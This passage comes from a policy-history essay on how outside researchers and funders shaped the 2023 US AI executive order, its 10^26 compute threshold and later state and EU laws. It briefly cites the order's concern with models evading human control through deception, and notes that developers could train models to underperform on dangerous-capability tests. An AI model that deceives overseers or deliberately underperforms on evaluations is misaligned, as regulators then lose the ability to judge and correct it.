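| 2. Developers must keep frontier models secure from theft during and after training, perhaps from 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 must tell the government what security they have | Weakened |
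| 3. Frontier models must undergo independent assessment before, during and after training, and the unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must share results of red-team tests. No independent assessor and no power to hold a model back | Weakened, with the power to hold models back absent |
| 4. A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety and security problems | No safe harbour. The closest thing is an advisory board | Absent |
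| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to screen customers. Federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it | Weakened |
| 6. Suppliers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | The same framework covers dangerous sequences, with no set length | Weakened |

The order weakened five of the six and left one out, but it adopted some parts unchanged, including the duty to report clusters and the figure of 10^26.

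Even the duty to report clusters covered fewer clusters than Alstott seems to have had in mind. The testimony gave more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example of a large cluster, but the order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Clark's cost estimate assumed that an H100 chip has a rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need 50,000 chips to reach the threshold, so the owner of a cluster of 20,000 H100s would not have had to report it.

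The second recommendation is the clearest example of the order keeping a number but changing its purpose. Alstott had recommended 10^26 as the threshold for a duty to keep models secure, but the order used it as the threshold for a duty to describe one's security. A developer with poor security could therefore comply by describing it accurately to the government.

Section 4 left out more of the third recommendation than of the others. Alstott compared the proposed assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Assessors would examine the risks before training began, test the model at regular intervals during training and review it again before release. A developer might then have to fix the problems they found before proceeding. Section 4 required a company to report if its own tests showed that its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but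 it did not stop the company from releasing the model.

The order directed agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen their customers' orders, but a supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore the framework.

Cruz was right about five of the six recommendations if "captures" means only that the order deals with the same subject. He was wrong if it means that RAND got what it asked for, and most wrong about the measures that would have constrained developers most. His letter also called the order a plan for the government "to control AI development", a description that fits Alstott's third recommendation much better than anything in Section 4. Advocates who want credit for the order have the same incentive as Cruz to overlook the difference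 between requiring developers to tell the government about a model and requiring them to get its permission.

The comparison does not show that officials disliked the stronger duties. The president was acting without Congress, under a statute on defence production that may have allowed him to collect information but not to license software.

### What matching words can show

The wording of the order's definitions is better evidence that its drafters used outside texts than the number in its compute threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order defines the models it is concerned with by three capabilities: making weapons accessible to non-experts, carrying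 out cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

These are three of the paper's four examples in the same sequence, and the last is in almost the same words. Two authors could easily both worry about AI systems that deceive people, but they are much less likely to both write "through means of deception" and follow it with obfuscation. The paper had been public for 116 days when Biden signed the order, so anyone in the White House could have read it. Whoever wrote the order's definition probably had the paper, or a related text, to hand.

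Cruz accused the administration of using Section 4 to restrict speech, but the order's definition omits disinformation, the one capability on the paper's list that directly concerns speech. (Developers still had to report tests of whether a model could be used to influence "real or virtual events", which might include disinformation.) Someone chose to leave disinformation out of the definition, but the text does not show who or why.

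The same definition describes a model that "is trained on broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision". *Frontier AI Regulation* uses very similar words, but it is quoting a report on foundation models by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that is well known in the field. The order's drafters could have taken the phrase directly from that report, or from any of the many documents that repeat it. A program that compared only the paper and the order would count the match as a second sign of copying.

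The figure of 10^26 is weak evidence for a similar reason, since two people could easily have arrived at it separately.

Dates can also mislead. Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed an order that fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and gives tasks to dozens of agencies, so the government had probably written much of it by then, and people at RAND were helping. Alstott could have been describing ideas already in a draft, in which case the testimony and the order both came from the same earlier work, rather than one from the other. The testimony shows that RAND was publicly promoting these measures by September 19, but not when officials first heard of them.

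A match also doesn't show whether an outsider volunteered a text or an official requested it. Suppose an official has already decided to regulate by compute and asks a researcher where the line should go. If the researcher suggests 10^26 and the figure goes into the order, the two texts will match even though the official set the agenda. This is more than a theoretical possibility, since the White House publicly requested comments and people asked Muehlhauser for a list.

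Companies were proposing similar measures, and some of their employees had helped write the paper that named 10^26. In July 2023 leading developers had promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release and protect the models' weights. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, AI labs as well as scholars had supported a compute threshold. So an official could have taken the testing and security duties from the companies' promises and only the number from the researchers.

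Some parts of the order, such as the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, appear in neither *Frontier AI Regulation* nor Alstott's testimony. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested leaving narrow models of that kind to more targeted rules. Lennart Heim, who had co-written GovAI's reply to the White House, disagreed with the biological threshold. In April 2024 he reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, but that one appeared to exceed the biological threshold. The first threshold that a known model appears to have crossed was therefore absent from the best-known outside proposals.

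### Copies and changes in later laws

The European Parliament and Council adopted the EU's AI Act in June 2024, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Heim attributed the difference from the American threshold to which models each government wanted to cover. European legislators thought that models like GPT-4 and Google's Gemini already needed extra rules, so they set a threshold those models would exceed. The American order applied to future models, on the view that no existing model was dangerous enough to be a significant concern.

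Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had probably crossed the EU's compute threshold with its Mistral Large model, and predicted that the EU would regulate more developers than it had expected. Since then, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has cited a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic wants American regulators to lower theirs to 10^25.

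The European text also counts compute differently. It includes everything a developer does to improve the model before release, such as producing synthetic training data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Heim thought this was impractical and would have counted only the initial training. He also advised the EU to say "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", partly so that its law would match the American order, but the final text kept "floating point operations". These documents show an adviser failing to get his wording adopted, which is evidence that lists of successes leave out.

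California copied the order much more closely. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, defined the models it covered with the order's own phrase, a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the bill also copied the order's thresholds for computing clusters. Wiener later amended it so that a model also had to cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, an idea close to one of Muehlhauser's that the federal order had left out. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

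Fenwick's commentary also shows how easily a threshold's meaning can change when it is copied. It says the order's figure of 10^26 applied only if a developer trained the model in a single data centre above the cluster threshold. That condition belonged to the planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The general reporting duty had no such condition, so a company that spread a training run over several sites would still have had to report the model.

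Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It repeats the order's phrase about 10^26 operations but, like the European law, adds the compute that developers use for later fine-tuning and other major changes. It has no cost test. Instead, its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The threshold therefore covers more than it did in 2023, because a developer whose initial run falls short of 10^26 can now reach it through later training.

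New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with SB 1047's $100 million cost test. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million if they were made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

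The states quite clearly copied the federal number, because California reproduced an eleven-word technical phrase from the federal order. But a state legislator may have chosen 10^26 only because the federal government had used it and companies already knew it, without being persuaded by any of the original arguments. The paper had offered the figure as an example, and the White House had adopted it as a stopgap. It still became state law when Newsom signed SB 53, eight months after President Trump had revoked the order.

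The Senate hearing may have influenced a later proposal by senators. Mitt Romney was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Alstott, so he had direct access to the testimony. He later joined three other senators in proposing a framework for extreme risks from AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the framework as requiring developers above a compute threshold to notify the government, evaluate their models and get a licence before deploying them. This resembles Alstott's third recommendation more than the order does. Congress did not enact the framework.

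Many advocates wanted other numbers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute updated after Trump revoked the order, proposes that developers register training runs above 10^25 operations and that governments stop those above 10^27. Aguirre describes the order's reporting rule as a "slightly weaker version" of the registration proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, of which four specify thresholds. These four cap training runs at levels from 10^24 to 10^27, and three of them also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, between 10^22 and 10^25. None of the four uses 10^26 for either purpose. It is therefore hard to read the American figure as the one advocates in general were pressing for, though most of these proposals are more recent than the order and have more drastic aims.

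### Danger and the amount of compute

Biden's order used compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. This left out, for example, a company that sells a small, widely used program for rejecting job applicants. Other sections of the order did address discrimination, workers' rights and privacy.

Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, raised two objections to the compute threshold in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*. Jernite thought that people had proposed it in "good faith", but that it was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models, which makes compute a poor measure of what a model can do. Jernite also argued that models with a much larger impact on society should meet a higher standard. Better measures of capability would not answer this second objection,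 which is that regulators should consider how people use a model as well as what it can do.

Some in the industry had already made the first objection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes Microsoft as calling training compute "imperfect in several ways and unlikely to be durable into the future", especially as algorithms became more efficient.

Defenders mostly conceded that compute was an imperfect measure and said they wanted it only as a first filter, with tests to follow. Heim compared the threshold to rules that treat vehicles above 3.5 tons differently or set a minimum distance for whale-watching boats. Such limits are crude, but people can tell in advance whether they apply. Other laws would deal with harmful uses of AI. Heim suggested that officials could count customers or users if they wanted to select models by their effect on society. Aguirre was less conciliatory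 and told ABC News that some of the opposition was an attempt to avoid regulation altogether.

Testing what models can do, the obvious alternative to a compute threshold, is impossible before training and had other serious drawbacks when governments were choosing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that testers had no standard methods and that thorough tests were expensive. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities. Cheating on compute is harder because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a worse model.

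The filter argument seems right about models above the threshold, where a mistake only creates unnecessary paperwork, but it is weaker for models below it. A dangerous model under the threshold never reaches the careful second stage, because nobody has been told to look at it. The threshold should therefore be set low, or should fall as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

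*Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated this and suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as algorithms improved. A rough calculation shows how far the threshold might have fallen. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the 37 months from the order to December 2026 contain about four doublings, a factor of around 17. A developer could then match a 2023 model that took 10^26 operations with about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The nine-month estimate is uncertain, and the result changes a lot with it.

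Heim had argued against lowering the threshold automatically, because society might get better at coping with a given level of capability. Regulators could then leave the threshold alone or even raise it, and they would still learn about emerging capabilities by watching the largest models. This reasoning holds only if the most advanced models also use the most compute.

Some of the Claude models that Anthropic describes in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. The problem is therefore no longer limited to small companies catching up with old models. It now includes the leading developers, the main targets of government oversight in the original proposals.

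Governments also have to take the developers' word for the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes have no independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run. Defenders of compute thresholds still often cite verifiability as an advantage of compute, because cloud companies already record how many hours of chip time they sell.

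Trump's June 2026 order does not use the compute filter, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks for agencies are similar to those in Biden's. Its classified cyber test is the kind of test Heim had expected to come after the filter.

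## Testimony from insiders, interviews and released records

The White House did not publish its drafts of the 2023 executive order on AI, so most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from people who took part in it or watched it. They have talked to reporters, interviewers and their own staff, and a few left records that the government later released. Nearly all of them had a reason to make outside influence look bigger or smaller than it was.

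### Fellows in Senate offices

In October 2023, shortly before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such fellows work full-time for offices that don't have to pay them. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy provided $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows.

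Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch. Besides AI safety advocates, the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows, and another Politico story reported that Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff who worked on AI.

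The placements gave Horizon's fellows access, but Politico learned much less about how they used it. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and science funding. Photographs showed two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

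Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that even then the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

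Open Philanthropy published the original call for applicants in 2021, before the controversy, which makes it a useful check. In it, the foundation refers to itself as "we" throughout and promises training, interview coaching and introductions to hiring managers. If consultants did all of this in the foundation's name, Levine's statement could be accurate, but it wouldn't show much separation between the foundation and the fellows.

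The fellowship called for applicants with an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, or with relevant experience or expertise. Someone who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe could qualify. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, some fellows have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a lawyer worried about biased hiring software would have had less reason to apply. The fellowship could therefore tilt what Senate staff knew about without anyone instructing the fellows, which is closer to a mobilization of bias than to covert control.

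Critics told Politico that the network would push other problems aside. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, cited bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as examples. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might deal with AI once and then stop paying attention. "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

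Raji and Venkatasubramanian alleged something like a nondecision. They certainly held the grievance at the time, and a shortage of congressional attention is a plausible mechanism. But neither named a bill or hearing that a fellow had kept off the agenda, and they cited no comparable legislature where the same issues had fared better.

The allegation grew stronger as other journalists repeated it. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Politico's evidence did not fully support these claims, and Lazzaro left out the replies from Horizon and the foundation. The Washington Examiner's story on Horizon reuses a quotation about conflicts of interest that Tim Stretton, of a government watchdog,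 had given to Politico. Someone who read all three articles might think that three separate investigations had reached the same conclusion.

### RAND and the drafting of the order

On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder had set up. He said he had shared the proposal with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Politico obtained the email. Hiday confirmed it and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was not yet final.

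Published documents don't capture emails like this one. It came five months before Alstott's Senate testimony, so some congressional staff probably knew his ideas long before the hearing. Politico does not report that Alstott sent the proposal to the White House. If he did, officials did not adopt its central idea of licensing, which the order did not include.

Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politicians rarely describe an advocate's effect on them so openly, although "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

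RAND received much of its money for this work that spring. In April, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy then gave another $10.5 million. Politico described this second gift as $10 million for biosecurity, but Open Philanthropy lists broader uses, including RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Luke Muehlhauser, whose twelve policy ideas also appeared that April, recommended both gifts.

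Hiday said RAND has strict rules against funders influencing its findings. A gift the recipient can spend freely is weaker evidence of control than a contract for a particular study. But Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it, so it may not have needed to give instructions.

RAND's role in the order itself has had several descriptions, most of them from RAND:

- In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner gives no source for the quotation.
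- In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, according to Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. The letter also relays a RAND spokesperson's milder description, which was that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions.
- In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers".

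These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who sends an official two pages of suggested text has supplied expertise, a recommendation and a draft all at once. RAND's researchers could also have helped a great deal without Matheny taking part.

The claim about requests matters more, because it implies that officials had set the agenda and RAND only helped with the answer. But the spokesperson's statement would also be true if RAND had suggested the reporting rule and officials had then asked for details. The spokesperson made it after Trump had revoked the order, when RAND was stressing how much of its work supported his AI Action Plan, so RAND had a good reason to say it had only answered questions.

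The claim that RAND wrote substantial parts of the order rests on Politico's reporting. Cruz and Fox News repeat it, but both cite Politico. The drafts themselves would help check it, especially with their dates and the emails requesting them.

### Officials who already believed in compute

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a different account of where the administration's ideas came from. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he recalled that a small group had arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important. He named himself, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins.

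Buchanan said the conviction came from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, which researchers worked out between 2018 and 2020. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic expressed the idea mathematically, and OpenAI's GPT-3 provided more evidence that May. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. When he made a similar point at a White House meeting, somebody told him that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that the meeting was about practice. Many in the group had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, so Buchanan thought the hard part was getting the government to act.

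This complicates the story that outsiders persuaded officials during 2023. Officials who had been writing about compute for three years did not need Shavit's paper or *Frontier AI Regulation* to know it was worth watching. They may still have needed help choosing a number or deciding what companies should report.

However, Buchanan was talking mainly about export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting those through the government, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone can want to keep chips from a rival because they believe compute is a source of national power, without thinking that American companies should report their training runs. Buchanan said that the controls made sense without any belief in very powerful AI, and that the official case for them had mentioned nuclear weapons and code-breaking. So the interview explains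 why the White House was receptive to a rule based on compute, but not who first proposed one for American developers.

The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also less clear than it sounds. Buchanan and Chhabra had worked at the Georgetown centre that received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. If that money helped them develop their ideas, some of the credit for American policy belongs to grants made years before anyone proposed the 10^26 threshold.

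Buchanan dates his interest in AI to 2014 or 2015. Gregory Allen, who hosted a public event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), recalled him writing a paper at Harvard in about 2016 on machine learning for policymakers, before the Georgetown centre existed. Buchanan's focus on compute developed between 2018 and 2020, and the centre opened in the middle of that period. So the dates don't show whether the foundation's money gave him the idea or just somewhere to work on it.

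People tend to remember having been right, and Buchanan was speaking after AI had become far more important than most officials expected in 2021. The *Foreign Affairs* article removes some of the doubt about his account, because it has a date and anyone can read it. His recollection that the rest of the group agreed, and that this was why the government acted, is harder to check.

While still in office, Buchanan had mostly credited colleagues. Allen told him that a panellist thought the executive order and a later national security memorandum read like the work of two different administrations. "It was written by the same people," Buchanan replied, and he praised Alondra Nelson's team in the White House science office for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He was defending the policy's consistency rather than recounting who wrote what, although his reply, taken literally, leaves little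 room for drafts from RAND.

### Hiring papers released in 2026

Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on in April 2026 concern how Matheny hired Buchanan in 2021. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also covers Horizon's fellows. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work for the White House, whereas Horizon pays its fellows from donations.

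The newspaper also reports that Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan later helped design the export controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Critics see a conflict of interest, and Cruz had earlier complained that people hired in this way might be serving their organisations' funders.

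None of this shows that a donor dictated a policy. Anthropic's defense of a rule in 2025 does not mean it asked for that rule in 2021, when the company was just getting started. The Washington Examiner adds that donors often support people who already agree with them. Evidence that a donor dictated policy would be something like a message from the donor asking for the controls, or a memo in which an official gave the donor's wishes as a reason for them. The newspaper reports neither, though hiring papers are unlikely to contain such evidence.

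The records are also poor evidence about the reporting rule. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, 16 months before Biden signed the order, and the newspaper connects his hiring to the restriction on chips rather than to the reporting rule.

### Seventeen interviews about company influence

Most of these accounts concern advocates and their funders. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They were interested in regulatory capture, which by their definition requires an outcome against the public interest. They promised interviewees anonymity because most information about such influence is private.

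Kevin Wei conducted 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The researchers found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals from people they knew, and deliberately invited people with varied backgrounds and opinions. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

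Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. The remaining four were with people at European organisations, three in the EU and one in Britain. None of the job descriptions mentions the White House, so the study provides little evidence about how officials there wrote the order.

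Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways in which companies can influence policy. He asked whether anything was missing and which ways mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two co-authors then coded the transcripts independently. These were the most common answers:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
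| Academic capture, such as funding that shapes research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| Status, such as deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture, such as sponsored content | 7 |

Interviewees mentioned donations and gifts as currently important in only four interviews. One interviewee said that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting".

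Wei and colleagues cite Bachrach and Baratz for agenda-setting but use the term more broadly. They count warnings that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, though these are mostly attempts to win an argument that has already begun. They also count offering a company's own safety policy as a model for the law, and choosing the measures officials use to judge whether a system is safe or fair.

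Some of the examples come closer to keeping a question off the agenda. An AI ethics researcher said that companies draw attention to the generation of text and images while uses in policing, the military and surveillance are ignored, and that companies respond to questions about those uses by saying the problem has nothing to do with them. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the … technical weeds", where they know more than their potential opponents. By that reasoning, a large developer would rather argue about whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 than about whether police should use its model. However, the case for compute thresholds came largely from AI safety advocates.

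The counts measure how many interviews included somebody who considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a policy. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting and four of donations therefore do not mean that agenda-setting was nearly four times as effective. Wei also presented the channels to the interviewees, so they only had to recognise them, and a broad category is easier to recognise than a narrow one. The experts may have relied partly on the same news stories, in which case the 15 interviews are not 15 independent observations. Since nobody asked how advocates or foundations influence policy, the study cannot show that companies did more to influence it.

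Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. A majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. This is mild evidence against the popular theory that large developers wanted strict rules to keep start-ups out. One economist said that raising barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions of dollars.

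The study has its own connections to this debate. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose Technology and Security Policy Center produced the study. Alstott directed the centre when he testified to the Senate. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the study. Open Philanthropy also gave the centre $6 million some time after July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, is among the many people thanked in the study's acknowledgements.

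These connections matter mostly for the choice of subject. Researchers at an organisation whose own influence had been in the news for months studied the influence of companies. They noted that other special interests can also shape policy, but left those to other researchers. The connections do not make the answers wrong, and the paper discloses its links to RAND.

### Who gains from each account

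Advocates and their funders have to persuade donors that their work makes a difference. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for potential donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service, and that more money could "secure additional impact". Matheny's remark to his staff about the executive action served a similar purpose, because the head of a research organisation naturally wants its employees to think that officials read their work.

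Opponents gain by describing the same activities as a hidden plan, because they can then dismiss a rule as the product of a network's manipulation without answering the arguments for it. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting "doom", and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics say the attack distracts from growing public concern about AI.

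Officials like to say that they make up their own minds. Blumenthal's spokesperson said that he "makes his own, independent decisions on policy", and Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson called Heinrich "the decider". Such statements are probably sincere, but they reveal little about where the senators got the options they chose from.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. In 2025, RAND had good reason to deny any part in an order that the president had revoked, but its spokesperson still said that its researchers had helped to inform it. That makes it close to certain that they helped. The claim that officials had asked for the help deserves less weight, because it serves RAND's interest. Hiday's confirmation of Alstott's email is reliable because it also went against the speaker's interest, as is the Washington Examiner's caution about donors, which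 weakens its own story.

Buchanan, a former official, conceded that in 2021 he had "hypotheses" about AI that he "couldn't prove to anyone". This is awkward for him because critics say he brought an ideology into government. He also called lobbying "a very key part" of how the government makes decisions, although he thought decisions on chips had mostly followed the facts. His praise for the paper by Anthropic's founders deserves less weight because he was advising the company by the time of the interview, as he disclosed.

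Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If licences would have protected leading developers from competition, as Raji argued, Clark was speaking against his company's commercial interest. Matheny, who in September 2023 joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, so the supposedly coordinated network was divided over its most ambitious proposal.

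## Case studies of questions left out or withdrawn

Researchers can find little trace of a request that a committee chair buries, but several exclusions in AI policy happened in writing or in front of reporters. Governments have limited what a report or a summit would discuss, exempted whole fields from a law, and called off an order hours before the president was due to sign it. Advocates may also have kept a demand to themselves. To call any of these a nondecision, a researcher needs the same evidence that the older studies of towns required: a comparable place or time in which the question came up, people who wanted it raised, and a mechanism that stopped them.

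### The scope of a report and a summit

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to prepare a report on how the state should approach generative AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that it does not cover how AI affects jobs, how large data centres affect the environment, or every way people could misuse AI.

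The working group explains that its focus on frontier models is "consistent with the Working Group's understanding of Governor Newsom's request". But by its own summary, Newsom wanted help with the "deployment, use, and governance of generative AI", which could easily include what happens to workers when employers deploy it. Either the governor's office narrowed the task in conversation or the working group did so itself.

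Californians did have the grievance. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 residents that found concern about jobs and the economy. In that survey, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Europe's rule on energy consumption offers a comparison for part of the environmental question. The evidence is weakest on the mechanism. A researcher would need to find a union or an environmental group that asked the working group to widen its scope, without success. The place to look would be the comments the working group collected on a draft in the spring of 2025.

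The report is also hard to describe as the work of one camp. Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, reviewed the draft, but Deborah Raji, a critic of the advocates' network, belonged to the writing group. The report mentions that a legal threshold could depend on how many people use a model, which reopens a question that the compute threshold had closed. It openly leaves out jobs and data centres and says that others should study them. On this evidence, the report has a limited scope, but nobody has shown that it suppressed a demand.

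The British government's AI Safety Summit is a stronger case because people objected beforehand. The government held it at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and restricted it to the risks of frontier AI. More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, had already complained in an open letter that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

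Marsh made a similar complaint in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written the week after the summit on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Marsh's examples included decisions about welfare and credit, Kenyan workers who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT, and residents of a Chilean district where a Google data centre could worsen drought. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had defended the summit's focus by saying "there hasn't been in-depth work… solely on the Frontier". Marsh replied that well-funded organisations, often connected to technology companies, were already doing such work.

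To show the imbalance, Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent in a year on lobbying the EU with the roughly €2 million a year that one philanthropic fund spends on advocacy for human rights and democracy in AI. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it covers a whole industry's lobbying on every subject but only a single fund's advocacy. It is also weak evidence about frontier risk, which was a small part of those companies' lobbying.

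The summit satisfies the first two rules. The EU was then finishing an AI Act that covers welfare and transport systems, so other governments considered such questions worth asking, and the open letter shows that people wanted them raised. The hosts' control over the programme is an obvious mechanism for leaving questions out, but it covered only a two-day meeting. Donelan argued that other forums were dealing with the other problems, and the EU's law, which Marsh cites as a better approach, supports her argument. A critic would have to show that the summit displaced work that the British government would otherwise have done.

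The limits on the summit's programme came to apply to the research of the institute that Britain set up around the summit, a permanent body of government scientists. This is the best evidence that those limits had a lasting effect. Marsh had hoped that the new national safety institutes would also examine labour conditions and environmental costs. But in February 2025 the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

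### Military and security uses in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, exempted AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the exemption to defence and national security. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did not include this extension. The next month about 150 civil society organisations asked the negotiators to reject what they called the Council's blanket exemption for national security.

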